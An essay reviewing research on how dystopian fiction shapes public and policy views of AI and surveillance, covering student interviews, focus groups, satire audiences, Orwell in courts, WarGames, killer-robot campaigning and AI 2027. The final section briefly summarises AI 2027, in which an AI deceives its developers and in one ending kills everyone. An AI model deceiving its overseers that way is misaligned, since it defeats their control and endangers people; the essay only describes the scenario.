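Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. When they described a bad future, they often began with a film, and many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third gave a title instead of a description, and one of them answered "Like the Matrix!" Another student described a world in flames, a war against robots and then a robot dictatorship, and added that this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Students who avoided the genre had picked up its plots from friends and internet jokes. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even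 I am influenced by it."

Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. Vicsek and Pintér suggest that even people who consider themselves unaffected may draw on these stories. That is possible, but mentioning a story is weak evidence that it changed someone's mind, since people can call a mean employer a Scrooge without having learned about meanness from Dickens.

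### The imagination gap

When the interviewers asked for a good future, most students had much less to say. One said that healthcare and education "would be much better" and that every country would be safer. Others extended technology they already knew, going from the robot vacuum cleaner to a robot that washes the dishes. The most common theme was that life would be easier. Students mostly imagined today's homes with better appliances, although they had described bad futures in which the whole of society was organised differently.

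Vicsek and Pintér call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They mean that people can picture bad futures with AI more easily and in more detail than good ones, because the culture around them supplies mostly bad ones. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine. A smaller number said the good one was, but Vicsek and Pintér compared those claims with what the students had described and suspect some wishful thinking. One of these students explained that he wanted the good future to happen and that imagining it felt "safer".

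The few films that students used to imagine a good future were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*. *Elysium* (2013) is an odd choice, because in it the rich live on a space station with machines that cure any disease, while everyone else lives on a ruined Earth. Some students took the idyllic early scenes of a dark film as a model for their hopes, though they knew what went wrong later. Designers may borrow from dystopias for a similar reason, if most of the detailed future machines that people know come from dystopias. This is conjecture, since none of these students worked in technology.

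The interviews suggest that people describe bad futures for AI in more detail than good ones, but they are weaker evidence that films cause this gap. People may simply find trouble easier to describe, whatever the subject. A wedding where things go wrong, for example, gives them more to tell than one where everything goes well. One student made a similar point, saying that bad futures have "more potential for drama". A researcher could test this explanation by asking the same people to describe the best and worst futures of something few films cover, such as dentistry. If the gap were just as wide there, films would explain little of the gap for AI.

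Vicsek and Pintér think the gap matters politically, because people who cannot describe a good future with AI will struggle to argue for one and can only react to harms. A few students felt this too, and one asked for "positive utopias" to strive for. Vicsek and Pintér recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and works backwards to find the steps that lead to it. They warn that technology companies could use such visions to make their own plans look appealing. Their argument about political consequences is plausible, but they didn't measure whether students with a clearer picture of a good future were more active in politics.

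### Danger a century away

Most of the students did not expect the future they had just described. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two thought it highly realistic. Nearly all the others were in between, like the student who said that the films all have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". Several pointed out that a film needs a conflict to attract an audience.

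Students typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, so they could accept a film's warning in principle but see no reason to act on it. Vicsek and Pintér call this "temporal distancing". Researchers who asked only whether AI could ever become dangerous would count these students as worried.

Vicsek and Pintér also fear that distant, dramatic dangers distract from present ones such as biased algorithms, although Hoes and Gilardi found no lasting distraction in their experiments. The interviewers asked the students about their visions for the next 50 to 100 years, which may itself have drawn their attention to the distant future and away from present problems such as unfair loan decisions.

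A few students thought that film-makers had made AI look too dark, and they became more positive about the real technology as a result. Vicsek and Pintér call this a "boomerang effect". If it is common, an extreme dystopia could win some support for the thing it attacks. But the evidence is these students' own account of how their opinions formed, and students who already liked AI would also have found the films unfair.

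The second group of students relied less on science fiction. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first group had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but this assumption was largely gone in the second group. Some thought that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerated, while others thought that its rapid progress made the films more believable. Many students in the second group still found it hard to imagine a future.

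ChatGPT may explain these changes, but so may differences between the people in the two groups or changes in news coverage of AI over the same three years. The groups were also small. If 15 of the first 30 students had mentioned some worry and 21 of the second 30 had, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The finding that 50 of the 60 students mentioned science fiction is more reliable. If the 60 had been a random sample, it would imply that roughly 70 to 90 per cent of all such students bring up science fiction in this kind of interview. But they were young, educated people in one capital city, and Vicsek and Pintér do not claim that the figure holds for anyone else. Engineering students, whom they deliberately left out, might have described good futures in much more detail.

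### Frankenstein as shorthand

The idea that people use film titles as shorthand comes from earlier British research. For *Science fiction fears?* (2008), Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. Ten groups began with genetically modified (GM) crops and ten with stem cell research and cloning. Most groups then discussed the other subject and nanotechnology, which builds things on the scale of molecules. This let Hughes and Kitzinger compare how the same people talked about different technologies.

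Participants named more than 40 books and films. About half of the groups mentioned Frankenstein, usually as a quick way of saying that scientists were arrogant or tampering with nature. The reference didn't always express fear. A woman called Olive used it to make opposition to GM crops look silly, saying that the phrase "Franken foods" made her laugh because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street.

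Hughes and Kitzinger found that the technology with the most fiction about it worried people least, the opposite of what we would expect if science fiction caused their fears. The table combines results from the groups with those from the same project's six-month study of the British press.

| Technology | Press articles that mentioned fiction | Fiction in the focus groups | Worry in the focus groups |
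|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 26% | Often the first source people recalled, sometimes the only one | Least |
| Stem cells and cloning | 13% | Frequent, but news reports mattered more | In between |
| GM crops | 9% | Rare, even when the researchers asked for it | Most |

When the researchers pressed people to name fiction about GM crops, three groups named *Jack and the Beanstalk*. They objected to the crops for other reasons: they distrusted large companies such as Monsanto, remembered how the government had handled mad cow disease, and wanted to know what was in their food.

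Three technologies are too few to establish a general rule. They also differ in other ways, since people eat GM food but had hardly come across nanotechnology. Still, the comparison makes it very unlikely that fiction was the main reason for opposition to GM crops. People can evidently organise their objections to a technology without a vivid story about where it leads, which weakens the claim that politics depends on such stories.

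The groups tended to dismiss the disasters in fiction as far-fetched, but they took the inventions seriously and pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one. One young woman described the film *I, Robot* as showing "robots taking over and everything gone digital", but she was interested in the cars that parked themselves, and other teenagers in her group were enthusiastic too.

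A stranger example involves *The Boys from Brazil*, a 1978 thriller in which a Nazi doctor clones Hitler. One man, who had followed the plot, thought the idea in it was "probably okay" and that the doctor had merely chosen the wrong person to clone. Many admirers of fictional surveillance systems might likewise blame the user rather than the technology. A woman in the same group, who had also followed the plot, found the film reassuring because the cloned boy was not fundamentally evil, which suggested to her that upbringing matters more than genes.

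Most people said they could tell fact from fiction, though some thought children or less sophisticated viewers might not. Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused the two. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they thought a clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same moment. They asked scientists to educate them, because otherwise "all these cloning films" would. The other groups often made mistakes by being too hopeful, which news reports had encouraged. Some people believed, for instance, that stem cell research had already made face transplants possible.

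Hughes and Kitzinger warn that people in a focus group may be trying to look sensible in front of others. A man who fears clones because of a film may cite thalidomide instead, since a real medical disaster sounds like a better reason. Focus groups are therefore good evidence of which arguments people find respectable, but weaker evidence of what first made them uneasy.

### The science fiction alibi

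Jenny Kitzinger went on to study how scientists and policy-makers talk about the public. Her 2010 article *Questioning the sci-fi alibi* argues that both groups blame science fiction for public worries and so avoid discussing what people are worried about. If a woman objects that one company will own the seed for her country's wheat, a scientist can avoid discussing the company's ownership by replying that she has been watching too many films.

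Pintér's (2026) Hungarian review of research on science fiction about AI and robots, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, points out a double standard in Kitzinger's account. Experts accept hopeful fiction inspiring scientists and regard it as vision, but when dark fiction makes ordinary people cautious, they treat that as a problem of ignorance. In both cases, a story has affected what somebody wants.

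Roboticists have expressed the kind of worry Kitzinger describes. In an article on Robohub, a website about robotics, a researcher recalls that many roboticists feared their inventions "would crash upon the rocks of public resistance" because the public had absorbed so much dystopian science fiction. The researcher's assignment was to answer "Why are we afraid of robots?" That question presupposes the fear and leaves little room for specific objections to specific robots.

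The focus groups support Kitzinger's main point for GM crops. It is harder to show that anyone blames fiction *in order to* dismiss the public, because a scientist who hears "Frankenstein" in every debate may sincerely believe that the novel is the problem. But her charge doesn't depend on that motive, because the woman's question about seed goes unanswered whether the scientist is cynical or mistaken.

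Her conclusion may not fully apply to AI. The Budapest students drew on films far more than the British groups did when discussing GM crops, so films may have contributed more to what the students imagined. But once the students had described a danger in the terms of a film, they could also dismiss it because it came from a film, as Kitzinger accuses scientists of doing with other people's concerns. Vicsek and Pintér suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble science fiction plots.

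### Judge Dredd and his readers

These interviews covered dozens of stories, but other researchers have asked why the audience of a single work divided over it. *Judge Dredd* suits this question well because it is both a dystopia and a satire. The comic strip has appeared in the British weekly *2000AD* since 1977. Its hero polices Mega-City One, an undemocratic walled city of 800 million people, where judges arrest criminals and sentence them on the spot.

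Judge Dredd began as the writer John Wagner's proposal for an "ultra-violent lawman" like Clint Eastwood's *Dirty Harry*, according to *Architecture, Violence and Sensation* (Smith, 2013). The strip made fun of this kind of policing, but Dredd was also the hero of an exciting adventure story aimed at boys of seven to eleven. Smith quotes the critic Brian Ireland, who writes that fans were "both attracted to and repulsed by his fascist tendencies" and that readers can see Dredd as a monster, an antihero or a superhero. Parents and journalists had recently forced a violent comic called *Action* out of the shops, but they mostly left *2000AD* alone because it looked like harmless fantasy.

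Ireland and Smith infer these reactions from the strip and its history. For their book *Knowing Audiences* (1998), Martin Barker and Kate Brooks talked to audiences of the 1995 film *Judge Dredd*. *Revisiting Martin Barker's Contribution to Audience Studies* (Deller, 2023) explains that they collected responses before and after the film's release. They could therefore compare what people had hoped for with what they thought they got, and much of the book is about disappointment.

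Barker and Brooks found that people judged the film *Judge Dredd* by what they had come for. Some wanted action and spectacle, some followed Stallone, some wanted to see an imagined future, and some had read the comic for years. A follower of the comic could complain that the film had betrayed Dredd, while someone who came for the action could complain that there weren't enough explosions. Prior commitments divided this audience, but many were to a star, a genre or a comic and had little to do with policing.

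A researcher who asked only whether viewers approved of Dredd's methods would have missed most of this. Barker and Brooks concluded that the trouble with audience research is that "everybody thinks they know what the issues are, before they begin". But a study of what viewers enjoy doesn't show how a film influences them. Hughes and Kitzinger looked in the book for help with their own research and found nothing about what audiences made of Dredd as a clone.

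Some readers admire Dredd for the politics that the strip mocks. *Taking the extreme case* (Barker, 1997) examines one of them, a fascist fan. His case proves that this reading is possible, but it doesn't show how common the reading is or whether the comic helped make him a fascist.

### Archie Bunker and Stephen Colbert

Two American studies of television comedy measured viewers' politics directly. *All in the Family*, which began in 1971, was about Archie Bunker, a working-class bigot who argued with his liberal son-in-law. Its producer, Norman Lear, expected audiences to laugh at Archie's prejudices and recognise their own. According to Cinema Scholars' *The Societal Reception of All in the Family*, the network, CBS, was satisfied with a survey in which most people simply enjoyed the programme and took no offence.

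In 1974 the psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach published a study of two samples, one of teenagers and one of adults. They measured each person's prejudice and asked what they thought of *All in the Family*. Prejudiced and unprejudiced viewers both found it funny, but most of the prejudiced viewers did not see it as satire, according to an article on Longreads. They sided with Archie, thought he won the arguments, and saw nothing wrong with his racial slurs.

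Vidmar and Rokeach attributed this to *selective perception*, the tendency to interpret a message to fit what one already believes. The CBS survey could not have detected it, because viewers who laughed at Archie and those who laughed with him would both have said they enjoyed the programme. Any study of dystopias that asks only whether people liked the film has the same problem.

In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) found a similar division among 332 people over *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny. Liberals were more likely to say that he was being satirical and didn't mean his political statements. Conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said, and to think that he disliked liberalism.

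These conservatives had noticed that Colbert was joking. They disagreed with liberals about which of his remarks he meant seriously and whom he was making fun of. A viewer of a satirical dystopia could likewise notice the exaggeration and decide that the film is mocking the weak politicians who made a ruthless police force necessary.

Neither study proves that prior beliefs caused the different readings. Prejudiced viewers may also have differed from others in age, schooling or how much they liked grumpy father characters, and *All in the Family* might have made some regular viewers more tolerant of slurs. But both studies found that viewers' readings varied with their beliefs, even though the studies were done 35 years apart and looked at different programmes and different beliefs.

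### How far comedy can stand in for dystopia

Archie and Colbert both voice views that their creators reject, and viewers have to infer that rejection. Some dystopias require the same inference. *Judge Dredd* and *Snow Crash* describe appalling societies in a cheerful or admiring tone, so audiences' politics probably affect how they interpret such works too. Politics should matter less for a book as openly grim as *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, although nobody seems to have tested this by comparing it with a satirical dystopia.

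Prior beliefs may also matter less when a story is about a new technology. Americans in 1974 had held opinions about race for most of their lives, but few people have firm opinions about satellite security, where Ashkinaze and colleagues' stories changed more minds.

The larger difference is that a bigot who cheers for Archie agrees with him, while an engineer who copies the telescreen may detest the Party. The comedy studies can therefore help explain the Torment Nexus only when the borrower misunderstood the author, not when the borrower understood the author and wanted the machine anyway.

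A study of a satirical dystopia could test both explanations. Researchers would measure people's trust in the police, then a few weeks later give them a *Judge Dredd* story and ask what its writer thinks of the judges. They would also ask whether real police should have any of the judges' powers or equipment. Selective perception predicts that people who trust the police will more often believe that the writer admires the judges. If many people recognise the satire and still want the police to have the equipment, misunderstanding cannot explain why.

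### From a story to a public concern

People may understand a dystopia exactly as its author intended and still do nothing about it. *Belief Initiates and Guides Action—Or it Does Nothing* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Communication Inquiry*, examines how reading and watching dystopian fiction can produce "civic and ideological connections" among audiences. The article, which takes its title from a line in Octavia Butler's dystopian novel *Parable of the Sower*, draws on theories of *public connection*, which concern how people come to see themselves as part of a world of shared problems that politics might solve. For example, a reader who finishes a novel about surveillance may worry about her own phone, but this private concern becomes a public one when she starts to think about what the law should allow and who else is affected.

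In their experiments, Jones and Paris asked people whether they intended to sign petitions or contact their representatives, but a reader might take smaller steps first, such as talking about the book with friends or noticing a news report she would once have skipped. Researchers can use interviews to trace these steps, but interviews are less useful for showing that the book caused them, because people who already follow politics probably also see more politics in novels.

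Hughes and Kitzinger recorded one conversation in which people connected science fiction to state surveillance. It took place in a group of Muslim women, the only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology. The women mentioned science fiction devices that can identify people on sight, then immediately discussed the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the changes in the law that followed. They feared that a "Big Brother" state would use the technology against them. Unlike the teenagers who liked *I, Robot*, who were thinking about parking, these women had a reason to think about who would operate the device. But a single group of this size cannot represent British Muslims, and the women might have been just as worried without the films.

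## Dystopian stories in public disputes over surveillance and AI

*Nineteen Eighty-Four* has given people, including many who have never read it, a shared vocabulary for arguing about surveillance. The women who feared a "Big Brother" state, for example, did not have to explain the phrase to one another. When a surveillance scandal breaks, people buy the book, quote it in court and accuse governments of copying it. It is harder to tell whether the book changes what anyone believes or decides.

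### Buying the book after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. They showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. CNNMoney's *Sales of Orwell's '1984' spike after NSA leak* (2013) reported that sales of one edition had jumped "by almost 10,000%". That figure comes from the edition's rank on Amazon's list, which had risen from 11,855th to 123rd (11,855 is about 96 times 123). Far down the list, a few extra sales can move a book thousands of places.

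The number of copies sold rose much less. Nielsen BookScan, which tracks book sales, recorded about 3,000 copies in the last week of May, 7,000 in the week ending 16 June and 6,600 in the week after (Publishers Weekly, 2013). Sales had slightly more than doubled, and part of the rise was probably seasonal. The publisher's spokeswoman credited the news about surveillance but added that sales usually rise at that time of year because of high school summer reading (Shelf Awareness, *It's 1984 All Over Again*, 2013). Booksellers had also moved the novel to their home pages, so some customers may have bought it because they saw it there.

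Far more people used Orwell's language than bought his book. In a poll that month, more than half of Americans agreed that "We are really in the era of Big Brother", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'1984' book sales surge on NSA spy scandal*. But in a Pew Research Center and *Washington Post* poll a few days earlier, 56 per cent of Americans had called the NSA's tracking of phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. Some people probably held both views, accepting the tracking even though they thought the era of Big Brother had arrived.

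*‘1984’ Is Back on the Best Seller List* (Begley, 2017) reported that the novel rose to second place on Amazon in January 2017. The trigger this time was Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, defending false claims about the size of his inauguration crowd as "alternative facts". Buyers apparently wanted the book for its official lies, rather than for its telescreens as in 2013. Both times sales rose after the event, so the book can't have caused the original outrage. It may have made some buyers angrier or better informed, but sales figures cannot show this. A researcher would have to question buyers before and after they read it.

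### Who Big Brother is, according to Russians

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, critics of the Russian government took up the novel too. Activists handed out free copies in the city of Ivanovo, and the novel became the year's most downloaded work of fiction at LitRes, a large Russian e-book seller. In May 2022, Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, rejected the comparison with Russia, saying that Orwell had described the collapse of Western liberalism, not the Soviet Union.

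Orwell drew heavily on Stalin's Soviet Union, and Stalin's successors banned the book for decades. But Orwell said he set the story in Britain to show that English-speaking peoples were no better than anyone else and that totalitarianism could win anywhere. Zakharova was therefore wrong about the Soviet Union, but the British setting gave her claim some support.

Her reading does not quite fit any of Stuart Hall's three positions, because she accepts Orwell's condemnation of the Party entirely and disputes only whom it applies to. The activists in Ivanovo also took the book as a warning, so they and the foreign ministry would have given the same answer to a survey question about whether *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes something terrible. A government can denounce Big Brother in this way and still keep all its surveillance cameras. The download figures do not show which reading the buyers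 preferred.

### Orwell in court

Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, so court records are a better place to look for the book's effects. Several American judges cited it around 2010, when courts were deciding whether the police needed a warrant to track people electronically. Older rulings had said that a driver on a public road has no privacy there, because anybody can see the car.

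In the best-known example, officers went to a suspect's driveway at night and attached a GPS tracker to the bottom of his car. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled that this did not violate the Constitution, and a majority of the full court refused to reconsider the case, Courthouse News reported. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, writing that Orwell's *1984* had arrived late but was "here at last". According to UNC School of Government's *Update on GPS Tracking*, he argued that GPS and phone tracking together amounted to a dragnet, but he did not say what rule the courts should adopt instead. ABA Journal's *Judges Cite Orwell in Opinions on GPS Tracking of Suspects* names two more judges who referred to Orwell, Diane Wood and Nicholas Garaufis.

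| Dispute | Who brought up Orwell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker fixed to a car in a driveway (2010) | Kozinski, in dissent | Government won |
| Tracker on a car driven across several states (2011) | Wood, in dissent | Government won |
| Request for months of phone location records (2011) | Garaufis, in the ruling | Government lost |
| *United States v. Jones* (argued 2011, decided 2012) | Justice Stephen Breyer, in questions | Government lost |

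In *Jones*, the police had tracked a suspected drug dealer's Jeep for 28 days without a valid warrant. Orwell's *1984* came up five times when the Supreme Court heard the case, according to KACU. Breyer told the government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, that if he won he would "produce what sounds like 1984". The transcript in Blackman's (2011) *Party Like It's 1984* shows that Breyer took the comparison from the defence's written argument. He acknowledged that the defence had an interest in dramatising the matter, "maybe overly". Dreeben replied that the Court should deal with "so-called 1984 scenarios if they come to pass".

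All nine justices ruled against the government, but for reasons that had little to do with Orwell. Justice Antonin Scalia had said during the argument, "That seems to me a trespass", as the Los Angeles Times' *GPS tracking concerns Supreme Court* reported, and his opinion for the Court relied on officers having physically attached a device to the Jeep. That reasoning did not depend on modern technology. Justice Samuel Alito objected to the length of the tracking, which he thought went beyond what people expect, and Breyer joined his opinion. *The Drug Dealer, the Narc, and the Very Tiny Constable*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds Orwell throughout the questions but describes the reasoning as hotly disputed. Sullum (2012), in *How GPS Tracking Threatens Privacy*, doubted that the ruling would prevent Breyer's scenario for long. Police can also get a suspect's location from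 a phone company without touching the car.

Orwell's prominence in the law is also easy to exaggerate. TeachPrivacy's *Judicial Citations to Literature* describes law professor Todd Henderson's survey of more than two million federal appeal opinions from a hundred years, which found only 543 references to fiction. Judges had used fewer than half of these to stir the reader's emotions. Kyle (2020) examined such allusions more closely in *Big Brother, Othello, and Dogs that Don’t Bark*. According to *Literary References*, a summary of the study, judges cited Orwell more than any author except Shakespeare. They used literature to compare facts, open an opinion, borrow another writer's eloquence and, sometimes, support the legal reasoning. Kozinski's sentence looks like borrowed eloquence, since his argument about the dragnet works just as well without it.

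The novel may still affect the law without being cited. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether a person expected privacy and whether society regards that expectation as reasonable. If millions of people read about the telescreen at school, more of them may grow up thinking that constant tracking is unreasonable, and a judge applying the test would consider that view.

The Supreme Court applied the same test in June 2026, in *United States v. Chatrie*. Police looking for a bank robber had used a "geofence warrant", which orders a company to identify phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that an earlier ruling had covered days or months of location records, whereas this case involved a few hours. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people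 keep their expectation of privacy even if they opted into Google's location history, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Alito and two others dissented, so although all nine justices had presumably heard of Big Brother, they still disagreed about what people can reasonably expect.

### Ronald Reagan asks about *WarGames*

Films have sometimes reached policymakers. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer, guesses the password and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly launches them. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release.

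The account of Reagan's response to *WarGames* comes mainly from *Dark Territory*, a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, and the many articles that retell it are not independent confirmation. According to MEL Magazine, Reagan put down his index cards at a White House meeting on 8 June 1983 and recounted the film's plot to officials and congressmen, who tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that Vessey came back a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

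On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the meeting, the White House issued National Security Decision Directive 145, its first policy on hacking. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) quotes the directive's call for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's telecommunications and computers.

The film probably prompted the president's question, which led unusually directly to the directive. According to Kaplan (2016), Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the NSA, who became the directive's main author. But specialists knew about the danger before the film. According to FindLaw, a few scientists had worried about such break-ins since the first days of the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet, and American intelligence was already using similar weaknesses against Russia and China. One of those scientists, Willis Ware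 of the RAND Corporation, had assured the screenwriters that their plot was plausible. Reagan therefore received an expert's warning through a Hollywood film, after the same warning had failed to reach him through the government.

The remedy came from Latham, not the film. He had been an NSA analyst, and his directive put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computer networks, including those of businesses and private citizens. The law barred the agency from spying on Americans, and Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, did not want a classified directive to weaken that restriction. He got Congress to pass a law that overrode it. A president had treated a film as a warning about hackers, and his officials responded with a plan that people who feared Big Brother would have opposed. A frightening story can draw attention to a problem while leaving the people who respond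 to it free to propose what they already wanted.

Reagan also took up only one of the film's warnings. In New America's version, he asked whether someone could "break into our most sensitive computers", and the directive dealt with that danger. It did not address whether it was wise to let a machine launch missiles, which the film also questions. In the film, generals hand the missiles to a computer because some of their human crews have refused to fire in a test, but the computer cannot distinguish a game from a war.

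Members of Congress also watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on computer security, according to BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*. They had a real case to discuss as well. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Without the film, that case would probably have raised the same question in Washington within months, though perhaps not with the president.

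### Joe Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. He had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried that day. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, said that if the president hadn't been concerned already, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

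Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, citing Reed's remark as evidence. The remark doesn't support that claim. Reed was commenting lightly on a president whom scientists had been briefing on AI, and his "if" implies that Biden was worried before the film began.

The dates are consistent with what Reed said. Biden had met the heads of AI companies at the White House in May 2023, two months before the film came out. On 21 July, nine days after its American release, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order.

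Reagan asked a general a question, the general passed it to an official, and the official wrote a policy. Nobody has described a similar chain of events for Biden. The film may have made the danger more vivid to him or given him an example to use in conversation, and either could have affected how hard he pushed his staff. To show that the film changed the executive order, a historian would need a draft that was revised after the screening, or a witness who remembers Biden asking for something because of the Entity.

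### The campaign against "killer robots"

Opponents of a policy have a reason to attribute it to a film, because a fear that comes from Hollywood is easier to dismiss. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons has faced this charge since it began. The journalist Joshua Foust, for example, suggested that some people object to the weapons because American science fiction has taught them that independent machines are deadly. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter examined the relationship between science fiction and the campaign by interviewing leading campaigners and observing the campaign's main events. There and in her other writing on the campaign, she describes a more complicated relationship than its opponents claimed.

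In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter writes that journalists were already illustrating stories about military robots with *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in 2007, years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013. Scientists alarmed by the real weapons founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. They were concerned about whether a robot could tell a soldier from a civilian, as the laws of war require. When they asked established disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they feared that people would see the issue as science fiction and accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears.

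If Carpenter is right, science fiction films delayed the campaign by making the danger famous but slightly ridiculous, so organisations with a reputation to protect stayed away from it. Neither the critics who say dystopias spread panic nor the writers who hope to warn people would have predicted this.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons adopted the name "killer robots", which they expected to hear anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared this to turning an insult into armour. If nobody mentions science fiction, he said, "it's the elephant in the room", so it works better to bring it up once and move on to the real world. The campaigners used the name in press releases, but with diplomats and military lawyers they talked about "meaningful human control" and the laws of war. Their mascot was a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham.

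Governments and experts met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Carpenter, no campaigner used *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* as an argument on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction wanted to discredit the campaign. One expert opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Jenny Kitzinger has criticised scientists for the same tactic.

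Still, campaigners evidently used films when these helped and disowned them otherwise. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told Carpenter that its first press release had said "we're not talking about the Terminator". Yet Carpenter's references include two pieces Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter attributes most of the science fiction language to journalists and bloggers. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post, she adds that silly references can ease tension in an argument and give opponents something to laugh about together.

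Carpenter also doubts that the films teach the lesson Foust found in them. On Duck of Minerva she lists armed robots that audiences love, including R2-D2 and the reformed Terminator of the second film, who protects a boy and then sacrifices himself. One reader objected that such robots may seem good only because they kill bad ones. Even so, Foust's explanation can't account for why people who have seen both kinds of robot think of the murderous one when they discuss weapons. Carpenter suspects that they were already uneasy about machines that decide to kill and picked the film that matched. Her survey experiment with Kevin Young, in which a reminder of science fiction affected only devoted fans, is at least compatible with her suspicion.

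After more than a decade of diplomatic talks, countries meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without deciding that it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed to start negotiating rules at once. The treaty body works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States also wanted fewer limits on developing the weapons. Military interests and the consensus rule explain this outcome well, and there is no sign that fiction influenced any delegation. However, the phrase "killer robots" from the campaign's name is still in use, and appeared in headlines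 from ABC News, The Next Web and Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*.

### *AI 2027* and the race with China

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four colleagues in April 2025. They wanted officials to read the story as a forecast. It follows an invented American company that automates its own research while a Chinese rival, which has stolen one of its models, stays a few months behind. When the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, the story splits into two endings. In one, the Americans keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control of the AI, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

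*AI 2027* is dystopian, but readers cannot dismiss it just by saying that the author needed a plot, because it was published with its reasoning, which they can check. The columnist Ross Douthat still brought up the *Terminator* films when he introduced his conversation with Kokotajlo. One of his first questions was "When will Skynet be fully operational?" (transcript in Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

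Millions of people read the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox. JD Vance, the American vice president, told Douthat that he had read it, in a May 2025 interview quoted in Faster, Please!. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on while America stopped.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about Vance's answer. Some thought the scenario had failed, since he had read it and still saw a pause mainly as a way of losing to China. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Both could be right. The story contains a warning against racing and a vivid account of a rival close behind, and Vance used the rival to cast doubt on the warning. He would have known about the rival without *AI 2027*, however. American officials had treated technology as a contest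 with China for years, and at a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Vance had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

He has also told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that the race to keep America's lead will be critical, according to The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. His public position therefore looks much like the one he held before he read the story. This similarity is evidence that *AI 2027* did not persuade him to support restraint, but it is not evidence that the story made him keener to race.

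How people inside the AI laboratories took *AI 2027* is harder to find out. Kokotajlo had worked in one and knew the audience, but staff seldom explain in public which stories influenced a decision to speed up or slow down. Much of the argument is about how the scenario might affect them. The notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, record the charge that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays on AI and national security, "hyperstition the race". A hyperstition is an idea that helps to make itself come true. An American executive who reads that China will race may decide that slowing down is pointless, and a Chinese executive who reads that Americans think this way may reach the same conclusion. This is plausible, but the laboratories were competing fiercely well before 2025. Showing that the scenario added to the competition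 would require evidence that someone changed a plan after reading it.

Kokotajlo defends scenarios as a way of testing plans. In an interview with Lawfare, he says that many plans stop looking workable once their supporters work out in detail what would happen. He extends the point to people without a plan, suggesting that *AI 2027* may show what muddling through would look like.

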